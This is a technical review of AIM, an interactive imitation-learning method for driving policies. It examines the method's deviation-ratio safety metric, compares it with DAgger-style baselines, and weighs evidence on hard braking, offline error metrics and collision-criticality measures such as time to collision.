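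AIM needs some demonstrations before it can train Q, so the expert watches the first two drives and intervenes whenever f = 1. This is circular because ε comes from demonstrations that do not yet exist. Cai and colleagues do not give the value of ε they used for those drives.

### The methods AIM competed against

Two of the competing methods were robot-gated. For Ensemble-DAgger, Cai and colleagues used five networks and a variance threshold of 0.001. Menda and colleagues' original version let the learner act only if the variance was low and the learner's action was close to the expert's. A robot-gated version cannot compare the two actions before calling the expert, because it does not yet have the expert's action.

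Thrifty-DAgger also uses the variance of five networks, as a measure of novelty, and adds an estimate of risk. The risk is 1 minus the estimated, time-discounted probability that the learner will reach its goal from the current state. In Cai and colleagues' set-up, the method called the expert when a state was in the top 5% for novelty or the top 1% for risk. Earlier results suggested it would be a strong method to compare against. Hoque and colleagues had tested it on a simulated robot arm that had to thread a ring over a peg, with a person giving the demonstrations, and the trained arm succeeded in 73 of 100 attempts. The arm succeeded in 57 attempts when trained with HG-DAgger, Kelly and colleagues' human-gated method, and in 24 when trained with SafeDAgger.

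The remaining methods in the comparison were cloning, HG-DAgger and PVP. To compare only the rules for intervening, Cai and colleagues trained every interactive method's learner by plain imitation of the expert's demonstrations. This removed PVP's distinctive part, in which the learner chooses actions by their learned value. Peng and colleagues had found that part important. In their MetaDrive experiment, PVP's success rate dropped from 86% to 22% when they stopped values from spreading to states without demonstrations.

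### Results in MetaDrive

Each method had a budget of 2,000 steps of the expert's attention. Every training step counts towards the budget in the human-gated methods, but in the robot-gated ones only the steps in which the expert drives do. Cai and colleagues trained each method five times on 50 maps, with different random seeds, then ran each trained policy without the expert for 50 drives on 50 other maps. The table gives average results, and the success rate is followed by its standard deviation across the five runs.

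| Method | Steps driven by the expert | All training steps | Success rate | Share of route completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cloning | 2,000 | 2,000 | 33% ± 4 | 62% |
| HG-DAgger | 900 | 2,000 | 61% ± 7 | 78% |
| PVP | 400 | 2,000 | 62% ± 6 | 77% |
| Ensemble-DAgger | 2,000 | 3,600 | 60% ± 9 | 54% |
| Thrifty-DAgger | 2,000 | 9,500 | 58% ± 3 | 73% |
| AIM | 1,900 | 7,700 | 82% ± 6 | 91% |
| The expert | – | – | 84% ± 5 | 93% |

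AIM came within two points of the expert and beat Thrifty-DAgger by 24 points, a gap several times larger than the spread between runs. AIM and Thrifty-DAgger had nearly equal amounts of demonstration, so AIM's demonstrations were probably more useful. The Ensemble-DAgger row looks wrong, because if it reached the destination in 60% of drives, it should have completed at least about 60% of the route on average, not 54%.

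The comparison with the human-gated methods depends on how much effort an hour of watching takes. AIM's learner had nearly five times as many demonstrations as PVP's and almost four times as many training steps. If watching is as tiring as driving, the human effort was equal and AIM is clearly better, but if watching is much easier, PVP achieved its 62% with much less effort.

Cai and colleagues report the best checkpoint (saved version of the learner) from each run, which inflates the results. If a method's true success rate is 75%, the rate measured over 50 drives varies by about 6 points from chance alone. If researchers then pick the best-scoring of ten equally good checkpoints on those same drives, the reported rate will average about 84%. All the trained methods presumably benefited from this selection, so it does not explain AIM's lead over the others, but it does make AIM's near tie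 with the expert less certain.

### The deviation ratio during training

In the published curves, AIM's deviation ratio fell faster than those of the two uncertainty-based methods, Ensemble-DAgger and Thrifty-DAgger, and stayed clearly below them throughout training. After about 5,000 steps, it was almost the same as PVP's, but PVP's expert had watched every step by then, two and a half times the budget in the table.

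AIM also had a lower intervention rate than the two uncertainty-based methods during the first 4,000 steps. Over all of training, however, the expert drove for 24% of AIM's steps and 21% of Thrifty-DAgger's. Thrifty-DAgger therefore probably had a lower intervention rate than AIM later in training, when its learner still had more to learn.

Cai and colleagues report that AIM reduces expert takeovers by 40%. The table cannot show this reduction because both methods used almost the whole budget. The reduction would have to show up in the number of takeovers AIM needs to reach a given success rate.

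Cai and colleagues go too far in concluding from the ratio that AIM gets help where safety is at stake, because AIM trains on much the same quantity that the ratio counts. Its alarm learns to predict where f = 1, AIM collects demonstrations there, and the ratio is the share of labelled states in which f = 1. A low ratio shows that AIM does what it was designed to do, and does it better than methods that rely on uncertainty, but it does not show that the learner avoided more accidents.

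A third set of curves is even more circular. For each method, Cai and colleagues trained a proxy Q-function with AIM's own loss and used it to score how far the learner's actions departed from the expert's. AIM also did better than the uncertainty-based methods on this score.

Their retraining test avoids the problem. For each method, they trained a new learner by cloning on the demonstrations the method had requested after the warm-up, then measured how often the learner reached its destination. The success rates for AIM's demonstrations and PVP's were almost identical at every dataset size up to 2,000 steps. The success rate isn't calculated from differences between actions, so this is better evidence that AIM calls the expert at useful moments. At PVP's 19% intervention rate in the main experiment, collecting 2,000 steps of demonstrations would require watching more than 10,000 steps of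 driving.

Cai and colleagues demonstrated AIM on a road with no other cars. The road had a curve at each end, with traffic cones and one roadblock on the straight between them. After 2,000 steps, AIM asked for help only near the cones and the roadblock, which the car could hit. After 3,000 it no longer asked at the roadblock, and after 4,000 it did not ask at all. Thrifty-DAgger asked for help along almost the whole straight at 2,000 steps and still asked near both obstacles at 4,000.

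### Which part of AIM did the work?

Cai and colleagues removed or changed one part of AIM at a time. Without the temporal-difference loss, AIM's success rate fell from 82% to 57%, about the same as Thrifty-DAgger's. So AIM's advantage in driving depended on both learning where the learner and the expert disagree and spreading that information to states where the expert had never driven.

In the second variant, Cai and colleagues treated +1 and -1 as rewards for the two actions instead of target values for Q, and success fell to 61%. Peng and colleagues explain why such a change is a problem in PVP. Learning from a reward requires data on which state followed the action. When the expert takes over, the simulator carries out the expert's action, so there is no record of where the learner's action would have led. The same gap exists in AIM. Cai and colleagues give no spread across runs for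 either variant, but both drops exceed 20 points.

AIM also led in MiniGrid, the grid-world puzzle, where f = 1 whenever the two actions differ. It reached the goal in 63% of attempts, against 42% for Thrifty-DAgger and 78% for the expert. The result supports AIM as a training method but does not test the deviation ratio, because MiniGrid has no labelled states to count.

### A program in place of a person

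Cai and colleagues list the absence of human experts among their limitations, and Peng and colleagues' PVP experiments show how much it can matter. In the PVP experiments, a person used a keyboard to train the learner in MetaDrive's safety benchmark. HG-DAgger reached the destination in 4.5% of test drives after 51,000 steps, 39,000 of them driven by the person. In Cai and colleagues' experiment, it reached 61% after 2,000 steps. Cloning also did badly with a person, succeeding in 7% of drives after 30,000 steps of demonstration, although the person's own drives had succeeded 97% of the time.

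The two experiments differ in their details, but the type of expert is a likely cause. A neural expert computes its actions from the same 259 numbers that the learner receives, so another network can copy it closely. A person watches a screen, reacts late, presses keys instead of turning a wheel, and does not always act the same way in the same situation. These add differences between the learner's actions and the expert's that the learner cannot remove.

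The deviation ratio would also be less reliable with a human expert. A key press probably gives a much coarser command than the expert network, so many ordinary corrections might be labelled safety-critical. A late reaction would put the label on the wrong steps. Because AIM learns from f, a person's inconsistency would directly affect its alarm. Whether AIM would keep its lead with human experts is an open question.

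### Agreement between two braking policies in CARLA

In a more recent study, *Explainable AI analysis of brake control in CARLA*, Wang, Ke and colleagues (2026) had nearly everything they needed to compute a deviation ratio, but used other measures. They wrote a reference policy that brakes according to a risk formula based mainly on the distance to the car ahead and the time to collision. They then trained a second policy to imitate its brake commands from 14 measurements of the traffic and the car, a process known as *distillation*.

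On held-out states from the reference policy's drives, the imitation explained 97.8% of the variance in the brake command, with a root-mean-square error of 0.034 on a scale from 0 to 1. Both figures average over all states, but the reference policy braked in only about 11% of them. It could plausibly have braked harder than 0.5 in 5% of states, since its average command when braking was 0.48. If so, with a tolerance of 0.1 on the squared difference, the same overall error would be compatible with a deviation ratio anywhere from zero to 23%.

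The test was also fairly easy. Wang and colleagues split the data into training and test sets by time step rather than by drive, so many test states were nearly identical to training states. None of the test states came from the learner's own driving.

Their other measure compares which inputs most influence each policy's braking. They ranked the 14 measurements by influence using SHAP, a technique that divides a model's prediction among its inputs. The two policies' rankings had a correlation of 0.85 in one simulated town and only 0.28 in another. Two policies can have identical rankings and still brake at very different strengths, so a high correlation does not imply a low deviation ratio.

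A tester could easily compute the ratio in this set-up because the reference policy is a formula that gives a brake command for any state in the imitation's drives. In risky conditions, however, a safety fallback applies the larger of the imitation's command and one calculated from the reference policy's own risk score. The fallback was active in 79% of steps in the first town and fewer than 0.1% in the second. The tester would therefore have to use the imitation's command from before the fallback acts, since a ratio based on the brake finally applied would attribute the fallback's braking to the imitation.

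## Whether large control actions, and deviations from them, indicate danger

The deviation ratio relies on the assumptions that an expert who brakes or steers hard is in danger, and that a learner who does something else at that moment is driving unsafely. Cai and colleagues do not test either assumption directly. Road-safety researchers have tested something close to the first, because they have long used hard braking as a stand-in for crashes, which are too rare to study on most roads.

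### Hard braking and crashes on the same roads

In January 2026, Google Research published a comparison of hard braking and crashes on about 165,000 road segments in California and Virginia. *From Lagging to Leading* (Li, Shahane and colleagues, 2026) matches ten years of police-reported crashes with braking data from cars navigating with Android Auto, Google's in-car system. *Hard-braking events as indicators of road segment crash risk* (Arora and Li, 2026) gives the threshold for a hard-braking event as a deceleration of 3 m/s², which is about 0.3 g and well short of an emergency stop.

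Hard braking is attractive as an indicator of danger because it is so common. In a comparison of one month of braking data with monthly crash counts, hard braking occurred on 18 times as many road segments as reported crashes did.

To relate the two, Li, Shahane and colleagues used negative binomial regression, a standard model for counts that vary more than a Poisson distribution allows. It has the form

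expected crashes = (vehicle-miles driven on the segment) × exp(b₀ + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + …)

Each x is a feature of the segment, such as the logarithm of its hard-braking rate, its road type, its number of lanes, or whether it contains a ramp. Each b measures how strongly that feature is associated with crashes when the other features stay the same.

The coefficient on hard braking was 0.23 in Virginia and 0.02 in California. Both are statistically significant, but Virginia's is more than ten times as large. If the logarithm is natural, a segment with twice the hard-braking rate of another has about 17% more crashes per mile in Virginia (2^0.23 is 1.17) and 1.4% more in California. The data include 100,000 Californian segments, which is enough to distinguish even an effect that small from chance.

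The case study is a merge between two busy freeways near San Francisco, US-101 and I-880. Drivers there brake hard about 70 times as often as on the average Californian freeway, and the segment has had a crash roughly every six weeks for a decade. With a coefficient of 0.02, however, a braking rate 70 times higher predicts only 9% more crashes. The coefficient for a segment that contains a ramp was 1.24 in California, which predicts about three and a half times as many crashes, and ramps can be found on a map without any braking data.

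In the same data, hard brakes are far more common than crashes, so a single hard brake reveals little about danger. Drivers on local roads in California braked hard 0.03 times per mile, or about 30,000 times per million miles, and the police recorded 7.54 crashes per million miles. That is about 4,000 hard brakes per recorded crash. Police records leave out many minor crashes, but even if there were ten times as many crashes as recorded, there would still be about 400 hard brakes for each.

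California's controlled-access highways had 0.003 hard brakes per mile and 5.07 crashes per million miles, or about 590 hard brakes per crash. On these averages, highways had nearly seven times as many crashes per hard brake as local streets. A fixed threshold would give hard brakes on both types of road the same label.

A correlation between road segments also doesn't show that any particular hard brake was a dangerous moment. At a junction where the lights change too quickly, many drivers might brake hard for the amber light, while a few run it and hit crossing traffic. The junction would have high rates of both hard braking and crashes, although the drivers who braked were behaving safely. Arora and Li write that their results don't show the risk of driving behaviour apart from location. The braking data also came from a recent month and the crashes from earlier years, so the correlation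 can only reflect things that persist, such as road layout and local driving habits. The labelling rule requires a link between the expert's action and the danger at one time step, which is a much stronger claim.

*Evaluating Harsh Braking Events as a Surrogate Measure of Crash Risk* (2026) has the same limitation. It covers about 45,000 police-reported crashes on New Jersey's interstate highways from July to December 2024, and uses a lower harsh-braking threshold of roughly 0.2 g. On one-mile segments, each extra harsh-braking event was associated with about 1% more expected crashes. Both the braking and the crashes clustered near toll plazas and complex interchanges. Drivers have to slow down at toll plazas anyway, so much of that braking was presumably routine.

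### Checking hard manoeuvres on video

Naturalistic driving studies come closer to testing the rule. Researchers fit volunteers' own cars with cameras and sensors and record months of ordinary driving. There is too much video to watch in full, so software picks out *triggers*, moments when the car braked, accelerated or swerved beyond some threshold. Trained analysts then watch the video of each trigger and decide whether anything dangerous happened. This gives a direct estimate of how often a violent manoeuvre indicates a real hazard.

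Dingus, Klauer and colleagues (2006), in *The 100-Car Naturalistic Driving Study*, recorded about two million miles of driving around Washington, DC. They hoped to tune the triggers to give fewer than 30% false alarms and miss fewer than 10% of real events. They could not do both, because car drivers brake and steer much more variably than the lorry drivers the team had studied before. They chose to miss as few events as possible, and viewed over 110,000 to validate 10,548. The validated events included 69 crashes and 761 near-crashes, which together made up less than 1% of the events viewed.

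SHRP 2, a later and far larger American study, recorded about 5.5 million trips by about 3,400 drivers. *Description of the SHRP 2 Naturalistic Database* (Hankey, Perez and McClafferty, 2016) gives the share of each trigger that analysts confirmed. *Using Functional Classification to Enhance Naturalistic Driving Data Crash/Near Crash Algorithms* (Sudweeks, 2015) gives the counts for the 100-Car study. A confirmed trigger in this table could be a crash, a near-crash or a milder conflict.

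| Study | Trigger | Confirmed on video |
|---|---|---|
| 100-Car | Braking or accelerating at 0.6 g, or somewhat less with a car close ahead | 32% |
| 100-Car | Sideways acceleration of 0.7 g | 3% |
| 100-Car | Quick swing of the car's heading one way and back | 2% |
| SHRP 2 | Braking at 0.65 g | 22% |
| SHRP 2 | Braking at 0.3 g on a freeway | 8% |
| SHRP 2 | Sideways acceleration of 0.75 g | 2% |
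| SHRP 2 | Speeding up at 0.5 g | 2% |

Very hard braking is the best of these signals, but more than two-thirds of the events it flags are false alarms. About half of the confirmed cases for SHRP 2's 0.65 g braking trigger were milder conflicts, so only about 11% of the braking events it flagged were crashes or near-crashes. The freeway trigger uses almost the same threshold as Google, and about 3% of the events it flagged were crashes or near-crashes.

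Even so, hard braking is very useful for finding danger. Analysts found 4,254 crashes and near-crashes in SHRP 2, fewer than one per thousand trips, so a signal that is right 11% of the time greatly narrows the search. False alarms were acceptable in these studies because a person checked every trigger before it entered the database. Cai and colleagues' rule has no such check, so every state above the threshold is labelled safety-critical.

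The evidence for steering is much weaker. Only 2% or 3% of the sideways triggers were real, presumably because many drivers take bends fast on purpose. A single car, probably with a faulty sensor, produced about 65,000 of the heading trigger's 86,000 activations, and without that car the confirmed share could be as high as 8%. But neither study supports treating a hard turn as equal evidence of danger to a hard brake, as labelling by action magnitude does. Speeding up hard was no better an indicator than turning hard, and most of its confirmed cases were crashes, where the impact may have set off the trigger.

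Information about the surroundings helped identify dangerous events. A third of the confirmed 100-Car events set off only the trigger that combined braking of at least 0.4 g with a car ahead that was four seconds or less from impact. Looking at the whole manoeuvre also helped. Sudweeks trained a classifier on the shape of the car's turning motion over two or three seconds, and it discarded 42% of the false alarms while keeping 81% of the near-crashes. The dataset had only 51 near-crashes, but the result suggests that a rule based on one time step misses useful information.

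It is harder to tell how many real dangers the triggers missed. Hankey and colleagues expect that many near-crashes, including severe ones, remain undetected in their data, because the severity of a near-crash is only loosely related to how violently the car moves. The definitions also favour hard manoeuvres. Both studies define a near-crash as an event that required a *rapid evasive manoeuvre*, and Dingus and colleagues suggest braking above 0.5 g as a guide to what counts as rapid. An analyst who follows this guide will more readily confirm a near-crash when the driver brakes hard than when the driver brakes gently in an equally dangerous situation.

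Dingus and colleagues had a category for danger without any reaction, the *proximity conflict*, in which the car comes extraordinarily close to something and nobody takes avoiding action because somebody hasn't noticed. The action-magnitude rule misses such events when the expert policy fails to react.

Cai and colleagues' threshold is within the range of these triggers. An ordinary car on a dry road can brake at perhaps 0.8 to 1 g, so half its braking force gives 0.4 to 0.5 g. If their expert drove like the people in SHRP 2, we would expect between 8% and 22% of its hard brakes to involve a real conflict. The share should be higher in MetaDrive's safety scenes, which are full of obstacles. But the expert was a neural network trained by reinforcement learning, and there are good reasons to think it uses the controls differently.

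### When the expert is a trained policy

People mostly save hard braking for when they need it, because it is unpleasant, throws loose items off the seats, and may cause a collision if the car behind can't stop in time. Training discourages a policy from braking hard only as much as the reward function penalizes it, and often there is no penalty.

*Is Bang-Bang Control All You Need?* explains mathematically why this matters. Suppose a system's state s changes at the rate f(s) + g(s)a, where a is a command between -1 and 1. The controller maximises the total over time of r(s) - c(a), a reward for being in good states minus a cost for using the control. By Pontryagin's maximum principle, a standard result in control theory, the best command at each moment is the one that maximises

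k × a - c(a)

where k measures how much a small increase in the command would add to future reward. The answer depends heavily on the cost:

- If the control is free, c(a) = 0, and k × a is a straight line with its maximum at one end. The best command is 1 whenever k is positive and -1 whenever it is negative, however small k is.
- If the cost is |a|, the best command is 0 while k lies between -1 and 1, and a full command in one direction or the other outside that range.
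- If the cost is a², the best command is k/2, up to the limit of 1.

The labelling rule roughly needs the size of the command to grow smoothly with what is at stake, and this happens only in the last case. With a penalty of |a|, a large command at least means that the benefit of acting outweighed the penalty. With no penalty, the size of the command does not indicate how much is at stake, because a policy will accelerate as hard to gain a thousandth of a point as to escape a collision.

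The standard MetaDrive reward doesn't penalize throttle, so the theory predicts full throttle on a clear road. But it doesn't determine the steering command when the car is in the middle of a straight lane, because steering either way gains nothing and k is zero. The policy may then steer gently or flick between left and right. The theory also assumes that the system responds in proportion to the command, which is only approximately true of a car.

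*Is Bang-Bang Control All You Need?*, by Seyde and colleagues, reports that trained policies repeatedly settled on commands near the limits even though they could output any value in between. The policies controlled simulated bodies such as a walking figure, a four-legged robot and a finger that spins an object. The team then trained two student policies to copy the originals, one restricted to the largest and smallest commands. The restricted student did about as well as the unrestricted one on every task except making a humanoid walk, so the original policies' intermediate commands can't have mattered much on the other tasks.

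The exception most like driving was a task in which a cart has to swing a pole upright and keep it there. The reward penalizes large commands. The policy used full force to swing the pole up and almost none to balance it, so the size of its commands did mark the phase that required drastic action.

None of these tasks involves a road, and the results don't establish how Cai and colleagues' expert drove. They do suggest a remedy: training the expert with a penalty on the square of each command. However, such penalties made it harder for ordinary policies to explore during training, because a policy that hasn't yet learned what large commands are good for receives only the penalty for using them.

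The rule can also miss a hazard because the expert brakes early. A driver at 50 km/h who starts braking 60 metres before a stationary queue needs a steady deceleration of about 1.6 m/s². A driver at the same speed who notices the same queue only 25 metres away needs 3.9 m/s², and only this second driver crosses Google's threshold. Hard braking by people therefore reflects inattention as well as hazard, which is probably part of why it is associated with crashes. A policy doesn't get distracted, so this part of the evidence from human drivers doesn't apply to it.

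### Whether the learner's errors predict its driving

The second assumption is that the learner drives worse when its actions differ from the expert's. Researchers have studied this mainly because they would like to avoid test drives altogether. Measuring a policy's error *offline*, by comparing its actions with the expert's in recorded states, is much easier than testing it in *closed loop*, where the policy drives and its actions affect the states it encounters next.

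Codevilla, López and colleagues (2018), in *On Offline Evaluation of Vision-based Driving Models*, trained 45 networks in CARLA to steer from camera images, while the expert program controlled the throttle and brake. They measured each network's average squared steering error on recorded drives at several points in its training, and also tested it on 25 trips in a town absent from its training data. Among the half of the networks with the lowest error, the correlation between error and success was only 0.39 in magnitude, so error accounted for about 15% of the variation in success. Excluding the worse half probably lowered the correlation, but testers usually choose among decent policies.

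Two of their networks had similar errors on the recorded drives. The first completed most of its trips, but the second crashed on every trip, typically because it turned at the wrong time or in the wrong direction. The second network's steering looked no worse than the first's except for a large error during one turn, which barely changed its average error.

That case supports the deviation ratio, which was designed to stop thousands of easy states from outweighing a few hard ones. Codevilla and colleagues tried several other changes to the measurement, some of which are also relevant to the ratio.

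Changing where the states came from raised the correlation most. Adding recordings in which random noise had pushed the expert off course raised it from 0.39 to 0.54, and using images from two side-facing cameras as well as the front one raised it to 0.77. A learner's errors are evidently more informative in states that the expert would not normally reach, which is a good reason to compute the deviation ratio on the learner's own drives.

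Counting errors instead of averaging their squares also helped. One measure sorted each steering command into left, straight or right and counted how often the network chose the wrong one. Its correlation with success was 0.65. This is mildly encouraging for the deviation ratio, which also counts errors above a tolerance, though the plain average of absolute errors reached 0.61 without a threshold. Giving errors at high speed more weight did not improve on the plain average, nor did adding up errors over consecutive steps, even though a steady pull to one side is more dangerous than a wobble.

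The result for a third kind of count, the *thresholded relative error*, fits poorly with the ratio. This count records an error whenever the network's steering differs from the expert's by more than 10% of the expert's command. If the expert steers at 0.6, the network may be off by 0.06, but if the expert steers at 0.02, by only 0.002. The measure is therefore strictest in the gentle states that Cai and colleagues' rule excludes, and it had a correlation of 0.64. It also identified the best-driving network in 10 of 12 comparisons, against 6 of 12 for squared error. Small errors in easy driving seem to matter, perhaps because they start a car drifting off its line.

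Some evidence from real video supports the other side. Codevilla and colleagues compared three networks that predicted whether a human driver would go straight, stop or turn. All three were right about 90% of the time on straight driving, but in turns the weakest scored 32% and the strongest 51%. Comparing the networks only at demanding moments separated them far better than the overall average did. However, the networks never drove, so we don't know whether the ones that did better in turns were also safer.

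### A harder test with more models

Codevilla and colleagues' trips were simple by current standards, and their networks controlled only the steering. Aich, Kulkarni and Ohn-Bar (2025), in *Scalable Offline Metrics for Autonomous Driving*, repeated the study with 82 variants of a stronger driving model on 36 longer routes in CARLA. They scored each drive by the share of the route completed, reduced by a penalty for collisions and traffic offences. The two counts that had done well in the earlier study did worse here, with correlations with the driving score of 0.22 for the left-straight-right count and 0.56 for the thresholded relative error.

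Their own measure, which multiplies the learner's error in each state by the learner's uncertainty there, reached a correlation of 0.69. They estimated uncertainty by running the network several times on the same input, randomly switching off some of its units each time, and measuring how much the outputs varied. An ensemble of separately trained networks gave a better estimate of uncertainty and raised the correlation to 0.80.

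Aich and colleagues multiply uncertainty by the actual error, so a state where the learner is unsure but right adds little to the total. Their result may therefore be compatible with Cai and colleagues' finding that uncertainty is a poor guide to when a learner needs help. Aich and colleagues also found that the uncertainty weights could all come from one model. With weights from a model trained for 40 epochs, the correlation across all 82 was 0.73. Uncertainty then serves as a label on the state, much as the expert's action magnitude does for Cai and colleagues, but it doesn't require the expert to take a large action.

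There are three reasons to treat these correlations with some caution. Many of the 82 models were the same network saved at different points in training or run with different amounts of dropout (randomly switching off units), so they are not 82 independent tests. Aich and colleagues also tuned how their measure combines different types of error, which would inflate the correlations if they tuned it on the models they then ranked. And when they drove a radio-controlled car along a pedestrian walkway, plain action error correlated better with the driving score than uncertainty-weighted error did.

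Neither team computed a deviation ratio. The ratio may well predict collisions better than the offline measures do, because a tester can score the learner in states that it reached by its own driving. Testing this would require a few dozen learners, each with a deviation ratio and a collision rate measured on the same maps. Cai and colleagues' published curves cover four methods, too few to estimate a correlation.

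### Safe deviations and dangerous agreement

Choosing the states carefully will not close the whole gap between error and bad driving, because errors of equal size can do very different harm. Aich and colleagues give the example of a car that can merge left or right with the same error, when only one of the two lanes is empty.

For example, a car travelling at 72 km/h (20 m/s) approaches a stationary lorry. The expert would brake at -0.7, decelerating at 6 m/s² and stopping five metres short. A learner instead steers into the empty lane on its left. Its action is (0.2, 0), and the squared distance from the expert's action of (0, -0.7) is 0.53. With a tolerance of 0.1, the learner deviates in every labelled state until it passes the lorry, so its deviation ratio for the episode is 100% even though nobody is hurt.

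A second learner brakes just as the expert would, but half a second late. It covers ten metres in that half second, so it can't stop in time and hits the lorry at about 28 km/h. At ten steps per second, it deviates from the expert in five labelled states and then agrees in about 20 more before the impact, so its ratio is 20%.

A dangerous error can also be too small to exceed the tolerance. Suppose the expert is braking at -0.6 with a lorry 80 centimetres to the side, and the learner brakes equally hard but steers 0.05 toward the lorry. At 72 km/h, this steering produces the violent swerve calculated earlier, about 5 m/s² sideways, and closes the gap in less than 0.6 seconds. Yet the squared distance between the two actions is only 0.0025, a fortieth of the tolerance. It does not exceed even Zhang and Cho's far stricter threshold for SafeDAgger, which is exactly 0.0025.

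Cai and colleagues cite earlier theoretical work showing that if an expert takes over whenever the learner's action differs from the expert's by more than ε, the learner can recover the expert's performance, provided that ε is small enough. But an ε small enough to catch dangerous deviations by the car beside the lorry would also count harmless deviations nearly everywhere else.

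## Other ways to identify a safety-critical state

The car beside the lorry is in danger because it has only 80 centimetres to spare, and neither the expert's action nor the learner's includes that distance. A tester can get it from the simulator, which tracks the position and speed of every vehicle. Several formulas use these positions and speeds to measure danger without an expert. Other methods predict crashes, compare the values of different actions or detect changes in the driver's behaviour, and most need much more data or computing.

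### Gaps and closing speeds

The most widely used measure is *time to collision*, which Hayward introduced in 1972, according to *Scenario-Independent Criticality Assessment and Prediction for Vulnerable Road Users in Autonomous Driving* (2026). When one car follows another, the formula is

time to collision = gap / closing speed

Time to collision is how long two cars have before they touch if neither changes speed. The tester labels a state safety-critical when this time falls below a threshold. *Evaluation of automated driving system safety metrics with logged vehicle trajectory data* (Yan, Feng and colleagues, 2024) cites earlier studies that used a threshold of 1.5 seconds.

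A second measure is how hard the car behind has to brake. If it brakes at a steady rate a, it uses up (closing speed)²/(2a) of the gap before the two speeds match. The gentlest braking that avoids contact is therefore

required deceleration = (closing speed)² / (2 × gap)

provided that the car in front holds its speed. Dividing this by the hardest braking available gives the *brake threat number*, which *Corridor-Based Monitoring and Emergency Braking Decision for Automated Vehicle Safety* (2026) traces to Jansson and Gustafsson. At 1 or above, braking alone can't prevent the crash.

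Suppose a car doing 20 m/s comes up behind one doing 10 m/s, and its brakes can manage 8 m/s², the limit that Yan and colleagues use:

| Gap | Time to collision | Required deceleration | Brake threat number |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 m | 3 s | 1.7 m/s² | 0.21 |
| 12.5 m | 1.25 s | 4 m/s² | 0.50 |
| 10 m | 1 s | 5 m/s² | 0.63 |

An expert that brakes exactly as hard as it must would have a throttle value of about -0.21 at 30 metres and -0.63 at 10 metres, because brake force in MetaDrive is proportional to the command. Cai and colleagues' rule labels a state as safety-critical once the gap drops below 12.5 metres, so it labels only the second state. For this expert, the action magnitude equals the brake threat number, which is the best case for using one in place of the other.

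Real experts depart from this in both directions. An expert that keeps a 5-metre margin crosses the 0.5 threshold at 17.5 metres, and one that always brakes fully is already over it at 30 metres. An expert that starts braking at 30 metres and holds the required 1.7 m/s² never crosses the threshold, because the required deceleration stays at 1.7 m/s² until the speeds match.

For steering, the size of the expert's action is a very poor stand-in for the threat. The *steer threat number* is the sideways acceleration needed to avoid the collision, divided by the most the car can produce. If both cars are 2 metres wide and in line, the car behind has to move 2 metres sideways before it reaches the other, which takes an acceleration of 2 × 2 / (time to collision)². That is 0.4 m/s² at the 30-metre gap and 4 m/s² at the 10-metre gap. If the tyres can also supply 8 m/s² sideways, the steer threat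 number at 10 metres is 0.5. But the car in the earlier steering example needs a steering command of only about 0.04 to produce 4 m/s² at this speed, so an expert that swerved would have an action magnitude less than a tenth of the labelling threshold.

*Criticality Metrics for Automated Driving* (Westhofen, Neurohr and colleagues, 2021) lists a combined measure, the square root of required deceleration squared plus required sideways acceleration squared. It has the same form as the action magnitude, with the advantage that both parts are in m/s². It's a slightly odd measure, though, because a driver usually needs to do only one of the two, brake or swerve. A car doing 20 m/s with a stationary car 20 metres ahead would need to brake at 10 m/s², which it can't do, but would need only 4 m/s² of sideways acceleration to swerve. If the next lane is empty, the smaller of the two threat numbers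 describes the car's situation better than the combined measure does.

All these formulas take little compute, and their errors typically come from assumptions about the other driver. Two cars travelling at 20 m/s, 5 metres apart, have an infinite time to collision and a required deceleration of zero. If the front car then brakes at 6 m/s² and the driver behind takes a second to react, the gap shrinks to 2 metres and the closing speed reaches 6 m/s. The driver behind now needs 6 m/s² to match the front car's braking and another 9 m/s² to eliminate the closing speed in time. The total of 15 m/s² is nearly twice what the brakes can deliver.

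Errors in the other direction are common at junctions, where the car ahead often slows for reasons a driver can foresee. In *Corridor-Based Monitoring and Emergency Braking Decision for Automated Vehicle Safety*, Gelso and Sjöberg address this by using the road layout to predict its braking and by combining the brake threat number with *time to brake*, the time left before the driver must brake fully. In the example above, time to brake is 2.4 seconds at the 30-metre gap and 0.4 seconds at the 10-metre gap.

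### Checking the formulas against crashes

To compare such measures, a tester needs an independent record of which moments were dangerous. Lee and Peng had earlier counted a moment as dangerous if the driver was braking harder than 0.23 g while already slower than the car ahead. If the car can brake at up to 8 m/s², this is close to an action-magnitude rule with a threshold of 0.28. Yan and colleagues objected that such rules are subjective and cover only car-following. They replayed each drive and calculated, at every moment, whether any path would have avoided a crash, given how the other cars then moved. A good measure should signal danger no later than the first moment when a crash was unavoidable.

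They applied this to 5,050 simulated drives of 400 metres on a three-lane highway, 50 of which ended in a crash. The first measure they tested was time to collision. The second, from the PEGASUS project, assumes that the other cars hold their speed and heading, and calculates how hard the tested car must brake or swerve to avoid them. The third, MPrISM, assumes that one other driver does the worst thing possible.

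MPrISM had the highest *recall*, the share of dangerous moments that a measure flags. But its *precision*, the share of flagged moments that are dangerous, was generally lower, and it gave false alarms during ordinary overtaking. The PEGASUS measure was about as precise as time to collision and flagged more of the dangerous moments. In one crash where another car cut in, neither PEGASUS nor time to collision flagged the danger, even after the collision had become unavoidable. Time to collision excluded the other car because that car was still in the next lane. For the same reason, it can miss sideswipes, and it does not cover cars that hit from behind.

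Yan and colleagues counted every alarm on a crash-free drive as false, even if it came during a near miss. This standard is objective, but it penalises a measure for detecting near misses, which testers of driving policies want to find.

### The probability of a crash

Bai, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Accurately Predicting Probabilities of Safety-Critical Rare Events for Intelligent Systems*, start from the outcome. They define the *criticality* of a state as

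criticality = P(critical event within a set time, given the current state)

where the critical event could be any kind of crash. This is close to what people mean by danger, and it doesn't require a separate formula for each type of collision.

The probability of a crash from a given state is hard to estimate. A tester could restart the simulator from that state repeatedly, with random variation in the traffic, and count the crashes. If the true probability is one in a thousand, 10,000 runs from that one state will produce about ten crashes, and the estimate could easily be off by a third.

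Bai and colleagues instead trained a network to predict criticality, using data with more than 10,000 harmless samples for every critical one. They first trained one network to score critical samples above harmless ones and discarded every sample that scored below a cut-off. They then trained a second network on the remaining samples, with one branch trained on both classes equally often and the other on the classes in their natural proportions. Finally, they fine-tuned the second network with dense reinforcement learning, which uses only episodes that end in a critical event.

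The goal was both high precision and high recall. On a simulated moon landing, the final network caught 99.2% of critical samples and dismissed 99.1% of harmless ones. But the training data had 12,600 harmless samples for each critical one. If the test data had the same ratio, the network raised about 120 false alarms for each critical sample it caught, a precision below 1%. For a simulated two-legged walker, the figures were 93.1% and 91.7%. If its test data also matched its training data, there were about 1,400 false alarms for each critical sample caught. A stricter cut-off would reduce the false alarms but miss more critical samples. Neither task involves driving, so the method's performance on roads is unknown.

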